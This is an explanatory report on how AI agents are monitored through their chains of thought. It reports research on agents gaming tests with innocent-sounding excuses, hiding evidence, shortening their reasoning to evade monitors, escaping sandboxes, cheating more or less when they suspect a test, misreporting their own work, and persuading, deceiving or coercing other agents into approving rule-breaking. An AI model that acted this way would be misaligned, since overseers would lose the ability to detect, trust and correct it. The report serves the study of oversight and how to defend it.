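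This is a hazard analysis, not an experiment. The researchers imagined an AI company, based on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and examined it with three methods that engineers use to look for dangers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. These methods are good at finding problems that arise between parts of a system even when each part works correctly. The researchers didn't measure how many faults reviewers miss with and without the agent's account, and a company's real procedures may differ from its public description.

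One of the methods also assumes that things go wrong because people are doing their best under pressure. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails if an agent is gaming its controls. The analysis therefore gives good reasons to look for anchoring in code review, but doesn't estimate how much damage it does. Researchers could measure this in an experiment by planting faults in some code and giving the agent's account to only half of the reviewers.

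According to the analysis, a misleading explanation could also do lasting damage. Staff tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. If reviewers accept an excuse every time it appears, the rule that flagged the behavior will seem to produce only false alarms, and someone may reasonably delete it.

### Protecting the monitor's judgement

UK AISI cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that applies to the remedies for this problem.

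One option is to have the monitor judge the agent's actions before it reads the reasoning. It would record a verdict based on the instructions and tool calls, then read the chain of thought, after which it could add a flag but not remove one. If the monitor performed as it did in UK AISI's test, it would miss at most 19 violations in 100, because the 81 flags from the first reading would stand. It might miss fewer, since the reasoning could expose some of the remaining 19. There would be more false alarms, because a good explanation could no longer clear an innocent agent without a further check. UK AISI compared two sets of evidence but didn't test them in this order, so the benefit is only estimated from its results.

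This remedy works only if the actions contain enough evidence to raise suspicion. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If an agent deletes a folder that contains evidence of its mistake and writes that it is clearing temporary files, the monitor will find nothing to flag on its first reading, of the command, and an innocent explanation on its second. Newer models also more often get past monitors that read only actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in a weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

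Developers can try to reduce correlated failure by using a monitor from another model family, but there is little evidence that this works. It should help to the extent that the two families make different mistakes. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and an excuse that would convince most people may mislead most models too. A developer could test this by giving several companies' models the same records of violations and counting how many violations all of them miss. The developer would have to let other companies' models read its agents' reasoning, which it may not want to do.

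Checking the agent's claims against other evidence has the strongest support, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. The monitor can recalculate the tax, try the step the agent described as blocked, or look up whether the target of an attack is a real account. OpenAI's investigating agents already run code and compare records with network logs. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other automatic records, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. Such checks take more time and computing power than reading, so a developer can't run them on everything. They also can't settle a claim about motive, such as an agent's statement that it meant to restore a file later.

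Logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, but he recommends preparing for models that are better at it. He would treat everything an agent produces, including its record of its own actions, as untrusted input, and would protect the systems that store and display those records as carefully as other critical security equipment.

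## Do training and being watched change what agents write?

Training changes what agents write, even when developers don't intend it, and at least one recent model also writes less in some tests when it has information that a monitor is reading. A short or harmless-looking chain of thought can therefore have several causes. Developers may reward or penalise the reasoning itself, training aimed at something else may alter the reasoning as a side effect, or a finished model may respond to information that someone is reading its reasoning. Developers can stop grading the reasoning, but they can't as easily stop making their models more capable or prevent them from inferring that someone reads what they write.

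### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent on software repairs, and a scoring program gives 10 points whenever all the tests pass. On a hard fault, an honest repair succeeds three times in ten, so it earns 3 points on average, while changing the test earns 10. The developer notices the remark "Quicker to change the expected value" in the agent's reasoning and adds a monitor that deducts 8 points when the reasoning contains a plan to cheat. An agent that announces the edit now earns 2 points. But an agent that writes "The expected value looks like a typo" and makes the same edit still earns 10 if the monitor doesn't flag the excuse. Training therefore favours cheating with an excuse over both honest work and open cheating.

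Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in a real experiment, described in their March 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and lowered its reward when a second model found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Some of the cheating stopped, but the rest became harder to see because the model wrote down its intention less openly. A developer who looked only at the monitor's flags would have overestimated how well the penalty worked.

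OpenAI has since committed to not putting this kind of pressure directly on the reasoning of its leading models. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues advised developers more generally to consider how each development decision might affect monitorability.

### Reasoning graded by mistake

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by giving some graders access to the chain of thought during some of its reinforcement learning. Graders are language models that read the record of a run and produce a score that feeds into the reward. They should have seen only the results. OpenAI discovered the mistake after it built a system to detect such errors and scanned its earlier training runs. Several released models were affected, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant and two small models, but not GPT-5.5.

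In its report on the incident, OpenAI says it found no clear reduction in monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would degrade monitorability, and it has kept its policy.

OpenAI showed an early draft of the report to outside researchers, who assessed it in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main lines of evidence: giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they produced, and the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability evaluations stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

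The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare remarks. The reviewer imagines that the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those runs. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so this would happen in about 15 runs in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to leave out such remarks and change nothing else. Its monitorability score would stay the same, because the evaluations cover things like hints and theorems.

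OpenAI's test of the graders wasn't sensitive enough to rule this out. A grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions, neither of which saw the reasoning. If the second pair disagreed 3 per cent of the time, the test could miss an extra 1 per cent of disagreement caused by the reasoning. One per cent of 1.5 per cent is a tiny share, but it would come to 1.5 billion tokens if the whole training run involved ten trillion, as the reviewer guesses it might have. The reviewer argues that this could plausibly be more training than researchers have used in almost any study of how quickly such pressure damages reasoning.

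OpenAI partly addressed this with experiments that deliberately applied pressure to the chain of thought. All but one of them affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. These amounts of training didn't change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer finds this evidence compelling for those properties. But a model might learn to drop a rare admission much faster than it learns to sound confident, and the reviewer would like OpenAI to test that directly.

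Even in the bad case, the reviewer thinks a monitor would probably still catch the model taking a harmful action, since the reasoning needed for the action would remain. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3 per cent.

How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it supports some claims with evidence it hasn't shared and keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer says the report would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

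According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing the chain of thought to graders in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The share for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 1.5 per cent, although the shares alone don't show how strongly the reasoning affected the rewards. The reviewer worries less about these particular errors than about companies making them in several models before anyone notices.

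### Can a reward make reasoning more informative?

Rewarding the reasoning text doesn't always damage it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that the outcome depends on how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the result. For the shop's agent, the two rewards conflict once the monitor deducts points for suspicious reasoning, because cheating without saying so then earns the most reward. But if a developer rewards an agent for keeping an accurate written count during a counting problem, the text that scores well also helps the agent reach the right answer, so the agent has a reason to use what it writes.

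The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks. In one, the model could put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model followed a series of coin flips to work out the coin's final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The researchers' classification of the rewards predicted how training affected monitorability. Both tasks are simple enough that a researcher can tell in advance whether the rewards conflict. This would be much harder to judge for a commercial model that learns from thousands of tasks at once.

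Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information from the reasoning = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading

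If an agent edits the test in half of its runs, an observer who has not read its reasoning has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given run includes the edit, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning is the same in every run, it supplies 0 bits of information. If reading it lets the observer predict the edit correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

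This objective needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misconduct, so the model isn't learning to get past a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that hadn't been made less monitorable, the extra training helped monitors and activation probes predict unsafe responses.

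That suggests developers may be able to repair some of the damage. But reasoning such as the typo excuse can predict an action perfectly and still mislead about its cause. Mutual information alone also doesn't require ordinary language, so private code words that always matched the agent's choices would provide the full bit. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a leading commercial model under pressure to hide something.

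### Side effects of other training

Training that never scores the reasoning can still change it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit rewarded in answers may spread to the reasoning. For example, a model that learns never to mention cheating in its reports might also stop mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and a new model may inherit whatever made the older model's reasoning hard to monitor. A reader of Redwood Research's review added that this training might do harm even when the older model was easy to monitor, because it could teach the new one that reasoning should look presentable. The reviewer considers it very plausible that such effects matter more than the accidental grading of a tiny share of the reasoning, and thinks campaigners and company staff would be wrong to focus too much on the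 grading.

Until this year, the evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning was mostly reassuring. OpenAI had seen no meaningful loss of monitorability in its own large reinforcement learning runs. Much of this training uses verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a software test. Developers commonly have a model imitate long worked examples before it practises on such problems. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that monitorability can improve as a by-product of this training. It also asks whether the improvement extends beyond the subjects used in training, which matters because many real tasks have no answer that a program can check. Earlier research on ability, which the paper reviews, found that skill learned from maths with verifiable rewards carries over to other subjects better than skill learned by imitation, but unevenly.

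The company's later study of models from GPT-5 to Astra is more pessimistic. Pachocki and his co-authors examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affect monitorability. They used two proxies for it, how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought.

Different factors affected the two measures. Models did better without written reasoning if their pretraining had given them lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For example, a model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Some architectural changes also helped models work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

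This partly explains why OpenAI could say in September that architecture wasn't responsible for Astra's greater control over what it writes, and then list architecture among the causes of less transparent reasoning in November. The November result links architecture to what a model can do without writing, not to that control.

Lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals in pretraining, so this source of opacity results from their success. A company can avoid a looped architecture or stop training on old models' reasoning, but it is very unlikely to deliberately make its next model worse at predicting text. Pachocki and his co-authors conclude that as models become more intelligent, it will be harder to monitor them through their chains of thought.

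However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, and that the ability to alter a chain of thought doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The study is therefore better evidence about the trend than about how many violations a monitor will miss.

### How researchers measure control

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is the share of attempts in which a model changes its reasoning as instructed. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities built CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, to measure it. Each task combines an ordinary test question with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to write only in lower case, add a given word to the end of every sentence, or solve a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model fails if it follows the instruction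 only in its final answer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports results for 13 reasoning models. The leading models of the time followed instructions about what to write in their reasoning in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 37.8 to 69.3 per cent when such instructions applied to their final answers. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times.

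These results were a reason to trust chains of thought. If a model can't keep one harmless word out of its reasoning, it will probably struggle to keep out a plan to steal a password. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. An automated search found prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Length alone may explain part of the second result, because each extra sentence is another chance to break an instruction. If a model breaks an instruction at random in one sentence out of a hundred, it will get through 50 sentences without a slip about 61 per cent of the time (0.99^50), but through 200 sentences only 13 per cent of the time. A model could therefore score higher just by writing less, so comparisons between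 models have to allow for length.

OpenAI also reported that the controllability score of one small model, a version of OLMo, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. This seems to contradict the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control, but both could be true. Training on maths problems doesn't reward a model for obeying instructions about style. Commercial models are also trained on many tasks that require following instructions closely, and this skill might spread to their reasoning. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI said in March that it didn't understand why controllability was low or know whether it would stay low.

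It also warned that the test measures whether a model follows a user's instruction, while safety teams want to know whether a model with bad aims of its own could disguise them. A model might be better or worse at hiding a plan than at avoiding capital letters. OpenAI proposed using the score as an early warning and reporting it for each new leading model.

### Astra's results

The warning came six months later, when GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, according to Financial Express. The figure was 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

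The three figures cover chains of similar length, so Astra's tendency to write less can't by itself explain the difference. Matching the lengths may make Astra look less capable of control than it is. Astra usually needs fewer tokens than older models for the same question, so a question on which it writes 1,000 tokens is probably harder than one on which an older model writes that many, and harder questions tend to lower the score. *astra is hard to monitor* also argues that the figures understate the difference, because Astra can compress its reasoning.

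The post compares this with Anthropic's Claude models, which used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and suggests that Anthropic's accidental grading might be the reason. The timing casts some doubt on this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1 per cent in the March study, according to The Decoder, but that older model isn't among the three that Redwood Research lists as affected. Astra has also now caught up, and OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought.

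This greater control matters because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had also become less monitorable. In tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, its chain of thought was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. On some tests, monitors still did almost perfectly or about as well as with the older model. *astra is hard to monitor* points out that the declines were concentrated in tests of destructive actions, secret side tasks and health questions, and interprets this as a sign that the model reveals less where its reasoning could count against it.

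A less sinister explanation, also considered in the post, is that a destructive command may take so little thought that the model doesn't need to write out any reasoning. If most of the decline occurred on tasks that are easy for Astra, much the same pattern would appear without any tendency to conceal. Comparing sensitive and harmless tasks of equal difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

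The cause of the decline is also disputed. Tomek Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's tests, attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline, but argues that the fall is bigger than earlier trends would predict. It notes that recurrent depth must have contributed at least a little, and that the internet text used in pretraining may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought. A model could learn from these descriptions that its reasoning is read, even before any training on tasks begins. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that repeats the training without such text, so the size of its effect is unknown.

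OpenAI could correct a mistake in training, but if intelligence alone is responsible, every better model will tend to be harder to monitor unless developers find a way to counter this. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the gain in control in future models, and is looking at training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment. Bakker and Anwar's method is an attempt at such training. If later generations decline as Astra did, the company expects soon to have significantly less confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misconduct. UK AISI reported in December that its pre-release tests showed a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

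The decline also weakens the evidence that Astra behaves well, because the monitor may have raised fewer flags by missing more misconduct. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol committed 100 serious violations and the monitor caught 90 of them. If Astra received 45 flags, it could have committed 50 violations with the monitor still catching 90 per cent, or 100 violations with the monitor catching only 45 per cent. The second reading is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's monitors also read tool calls, and monitors that read only actions reportedly did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better in separate OpenAI tests of behaviour.

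### When the model learns it has readers

In one test, OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought. Financial Express reports that in some cases the model then produced substantially fewer reasoning tokens, and that some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't tried to evade the monitor when given such a notice.

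A shorter chain of thought doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding something, since a notice about monitoring might make it more concise in general. To tell the difference, researchers need to compare the effect on forbidden work with the effect on ordinary work. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | No notice | Told of monitoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 1,000 tokens | 900 tokens | −100 |
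| Forbidden task | 1,000 tokens | 300 tokens | −700 |

In this example, the notice shortens all reasoning by about 100 tokens, and by another 600 when the task is forbidden. Korbak described Astra's real response as similar, saying that its reasoning shortened disproportionately and that this helped it get past monitors that read only the chain of thought. He added that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice also read actions and still worked reliably.

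*astra is hard to monitor* takes the response as strong evidence that Astra recognises when it is doing something wrong. The test supports at least the narrower conclusion that Astra distinguishes work a monitor would object to from work it would accept, and that this affects how much Astra writes. A model could learn this distinction without anything like guilt.

Astra seems able to make its reasoning less informative but not more. When researchers asked it to be easier to monitor, its reasoning didn't become more informative, so a developer can't undo the loss by adding such a request to the instructions.

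OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. This fairly describes how likely the behaviour is today, but it is less reassuring about later models, because a model that had its own reason to evade monitors would not need to be told to.

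### Recognising a test

Telling a model that it has readers is artificial, but models often guess this without being told. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. More capable models more easily notice signs of a test, such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular response. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that even simulations based on real conversations have this problem, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

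*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a long task. The real-use examples were comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the test, the models wrote that they were probably being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In the Codex records, the rates were 4.6 to 23.5 per cent.

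The models behaved worse when they suspected a test. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is how the models interpreted the test's purpose. An agent that finds a note that reads "Do not change this file" may take it for a genuine warning. Or it may decide that the researchers planted the note as a malicious instruction to see whether the agent can be distracted from its task, in which case ignoring the note looks like the right answer. Attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model guessed the test's true purpose, and 22.8 per cent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting planted instructions.

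That comparison could mislead, because the attempts where a model guessed correctly might also have been the easier ones. So the researchers ran an experiment that varied what the model was told. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is much better evidence that the model's idea of the purpose affects what it does. The comparison with real use is less reliable, because the researchers could match the situations only roughly and had only six models.

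Another model's results went the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

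The added line reveals both that this is a test and that behaviour is what counts, so the result needn't conflict with OpenAI's finding that announcing a test has little effect by itself. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the wording change that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, and calls the conclusions very tentative. A separate check gives another reason not to trust apparent good behaviour in a test without verifying it. Some of Fable 5.2's runs had looked honest because of what the model said about its solutions, but peralice compared these statements with the code and found them false.

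OpenAI uses the term verbalised metagaming for reasoning in which a model considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. An agent might write, "They probably only check that the last line says 'passed'," and still repair the fault properly. If it instead prints "passed" without repairing the fault, OpenAI calls this oversight gaming, because the agent has acted on its guess in a way that makes the test result misleading. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress that it measures only the metagaming that appears in the chain of thought.

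A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Exame notes that the rates from the Codex study count only suspicions the models wrote down, and don't prove that the models deliberately hid anything. A low rate is equally hard to interpret, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to state its suspicions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware, including when it doesn't say so.

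Anthropic has tried to measure whether models recognise a test without saying so. An automated investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states during a simulated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the judge could connect this recognition to a particular choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

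cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The OpenAI and Fable results show why the direction matters. If recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better, its audit would understate how often it misbehaves in real use. If it made the model misread the purpose of the audit, as OpenAI's models seem to have done, the audit might overstate it.

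## What happens when other agents read the reasoning?

An agent that can read another agent's reasoning is more likely to adopt its conclusion, even when the conclusion is wrong. *Reasoning or Rambling* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave up correct answers more often when they were shown the reasoning, by an average of 21 percentage points. Much of this increase seems to come from the length of the text rather than the quality of the argument. Most other evidence on influence between agents concerns messages written for a reader, so it may not apply to chains of thought.

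### Four effects of the same text

Suppose the shop's developers let the agent that releases the software read the first agent's chain of thought. In it, the first agent wrote: "The function rounds each item before adding, so the total is 12.00. The expected 11.99 looks like a typo. Change the test, then merge before six. Invoices should use 12.00 too."

The release agent may learn something from the text. It had blamed the penny on the tax rate, but now it learns about the rounding, repeats the sum and tells the first agent that £11.99 was right. It couldn't have corrected this error from the message "Tax fix done and tested", which doesn't mention rounding.

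The text may instead persuade the release agent. The agent first intends to block the edit, because the programmer said not to change the tests. Then it reads that the value looks like a typo and decides the edit is acceptable, without repeating the sum.

The release agent may also treat part of the text as an instruction. The first agent wrote "merge before six" as a note to itself, but the release agent obeys it and merges the code without assessing the test. Agents often write such notes while they work, so this could happen more easily with a chain of thought than with a message.

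Finally, the text may help several agents coordinate. The release agent and a third agent, which prepares the invoices, both read the last sentence and start to use £12.00. The three agents now follow a common plan that no person approved. The tests, the software and the invoices all use the same wrong total, so an agent that checks one against another will find no discrepancy.

A safeguard against one effect may not work against another. A rule that agents may take merge commands only from the programmer would stop the release agent from obeying the note, but it wouldn't help if the release agent had authority to merge and the reasoning had convinced it that the edit was harmless.

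### Persuasion with and without the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open models. Three can run with reasoning on or off, so the researchers had ten versions to pair with one another.

For factual questions, they used almost 10,000 items from MMLU, one of the exams in the hint experiments, and kept those the receiving model had answered correctly. They told the persuading model to assume a particular wrong answer was true and explain why it made sense. The receiving model read the explanation and answered again. The persuasion rate is the share of cases where it switched to the wrong answer.

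The researchers also used 1,000 debatable claims that a model could support, oppose or stay neutral on. The persuading model tried to move the other by one step, for example from support to neutral. Models changed position more readily on these claims than on factual questions.

The average increase of 21 points on factual questions appeared when the receiving model saw both the finished explanation and the thinking that the persuading model had written beforehand. In another condition, the persuading model still reasoned, but the researchers showed only the finished explanation. The persuasion rate was then 8.7 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash than when the same model didn't reason, 2.4 points lower for Qwen3-32B, and 1.7 points higher for Hunyuan-7B. So reasoning didn't generally help these models write a more convincing explanation.

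Reasoning also made the receiving models harder to mislead. Switching it on lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when the persuading model's thinking was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step helped slightly. Weaker receiving models were persuaded more often, while the persuading model's ability made less difference.

### Longer text or better argument?

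To find out why visible reasoning was persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text, keeping the finished explanation each time. Hunyuan-7B was the persuading model and Qwen2.5-7B was the receiving model.

| Text shown in addition to the explanation | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuading model's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
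| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding thus produced most of the increase that real reasoning did. Longer padding also had a larger effect. The persuasion rate was 47.0 per cent with 20 tokens of padding, about the same as with none, and 67.8 per cent with 1,000 tokens.

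In another test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with one sentence that restated the conclusion, and padded it to the average length of the real reasoning (362 tokens). The rate was about 73 per cent, higher than with the reasoning itself. For this pair of models, length and a clear restatement of the conclusion explain the effect better than the quality of the argument does.

The content of the reasoning still mattered, as the last row of the table shows. When the researchers inserted reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for the same question, the receiving model switched less often than when it saw no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. For instance, Gemini might have mentioned the right answer before arguing for the wrong one. If so, an agent's visible doubts could keep a reader from accepting a wrong conclusion, and a polished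 message that left them out would remove that protection.

The detailed tests used two small models. The receiving model was told to reply with a single letter, so it could not examine the argument in writing the way an agent reviewing code could. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. When the researchers swapped the two, the overall pattern remained but the rates changed, so the percentages are less reliable than the comparison between conditions.

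Zhao and colleagues also tried to defend the receiving model by telling it to look for misleading or irrelevant statements and explain why these shouldn't affect its answer. Several models then switched answers less often. The researchers warn that this instruction can also stop a model from accepting a good correction, and that a persuading model might learn to get around it.

### Chains of three agents

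In a larger system, an argument may reach an agent second-hand. Zhao and colleagues had one agent try to persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third agent of whatever it now believed. The third agent read an argument written by the second, so these tests cover restated views, not reasoning passed along unchanged.

On factual questions, influence often weakened when it passed through an intermediate agent. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2 per cent of cases directly, but in only 19.6 per cent through Llama-3-8B. The researchers suggest that the middle agent picked up the conclusion but couldn't rebuild the argument for it.

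On matters of opinion, persuasion sometimes succeeded more often with an intermediary. Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 directly in 10.9 per cent of cases. The rate was 23.5 per cent with one agent between them, 31.7 per cent with two and 21.2 per cent with three. Reversing the order of the two intermediaries reduced the rate from 31.7 to 22.2 per cent. A developer therefore can't use tests on pairs of agents to predict how far a view will spread.

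### Could shared reasoning improve the answers?

Zhao and colleagues tested only cases where an agent started with a correct answer and another agent argued for a wrong one, so their experiment could detect harm from sharing reasoning but no benefit. The same readiness to switch answers would be useful if the other agent were right.

Suppose two agents disagree on 100 questions. The first is right on 60, the second is right on 30, and both are wrong on 10. When the first agent shows its reasoning, the second adopts its answer in 20 more cases. If the second agent switches without regard to who is right, it should gain about 12 correct answers and lose about 6. If the two agents' scores were reversed, it would gain about 6 and lose about 12.

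Sharing can therefore improve accuracy even when the reader judges arguments badly, as long as the better-informed agent does the persuading. A reader that judges them well would do even better, because it would change its answer mainly when the other agent was right. But the padding results suggest that a weak agent could win many disagreements by writing more. Zhao and colleagues call the deliberate version a filibuster attack, in which one agent floods a group decision with long, empty arguments.

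The case for mutual checking is stronger. A monitor is a model reading another agent's reasoning, and in OpenAI's tests monitors almost always did better with the reasoning than without it. Zhao and colleagues describe research on debate, in which several agents propose solutions to the same problem, criticise one another's work and revise their own. They credit debate with more varied ideas and better solutions. For agents that make final decisions, such as approving code, they recommend models that reason before they answer, since these were harder to mislead. That benefit comes from the deciding agent's own reasoning and doesn't require agents to exchange chains of thought.

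### Influence through messages

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models in more realistic work, where the agents communicated through messages. In three of the five settings, one agent asked a second to approve something that broke the rules, such as code with a known security flaw. The second agent had a policy or other reference document to check the request against. The researchers told the first agent to get approval through persuasion (arguments and framing), deception (false information) or coercion (threats and penalties).

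On average across the three settings, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19 and the instruction to coerce by 6. The figure for coercion is low partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. In runs where the agent did try to coerce, it raised approvals by about 15 points.

Some of these gains may come from persistence. In the comparison runs, the conversation ended at the reviewer's first decision, but an agent with instructions to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection. In 57 per cent of the persuasion runs, the agent made a false claim, although its instructions forbade this. The average effect of persuasion was similar when the researchers left those runs out, so false claims don't seem to account for the whole effect.

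Reviewers handled threats better than they handled false claims. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason, though a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it. In code review, an agent might make a false claim about how the company would run the software, and the reviewer would repeat it as fact despite being unable to check it.

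A reviewer who could read the other agent's chain of thought might have noticed some of these lies. After each run, the researchers asked the influencing agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. In the deception runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all its false claims, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged only 18 per cent. Visible reasoning might therefore expose one model's deception much more often than another's, though the experiment didn't test this.

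In the other two settings, the agents had equal standing. In one, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. Without instructions to apply pressure, the first assistant got its preferred time in 2.7 per cent of runs. Persuasion raised this to 36.3 per cent, but a similar share of negotiations ended with no meeting, often because the first assistant rejected a compromise. Deception got the preferred time in 69.7 per cent of runs and led to fewer failed negotiations.

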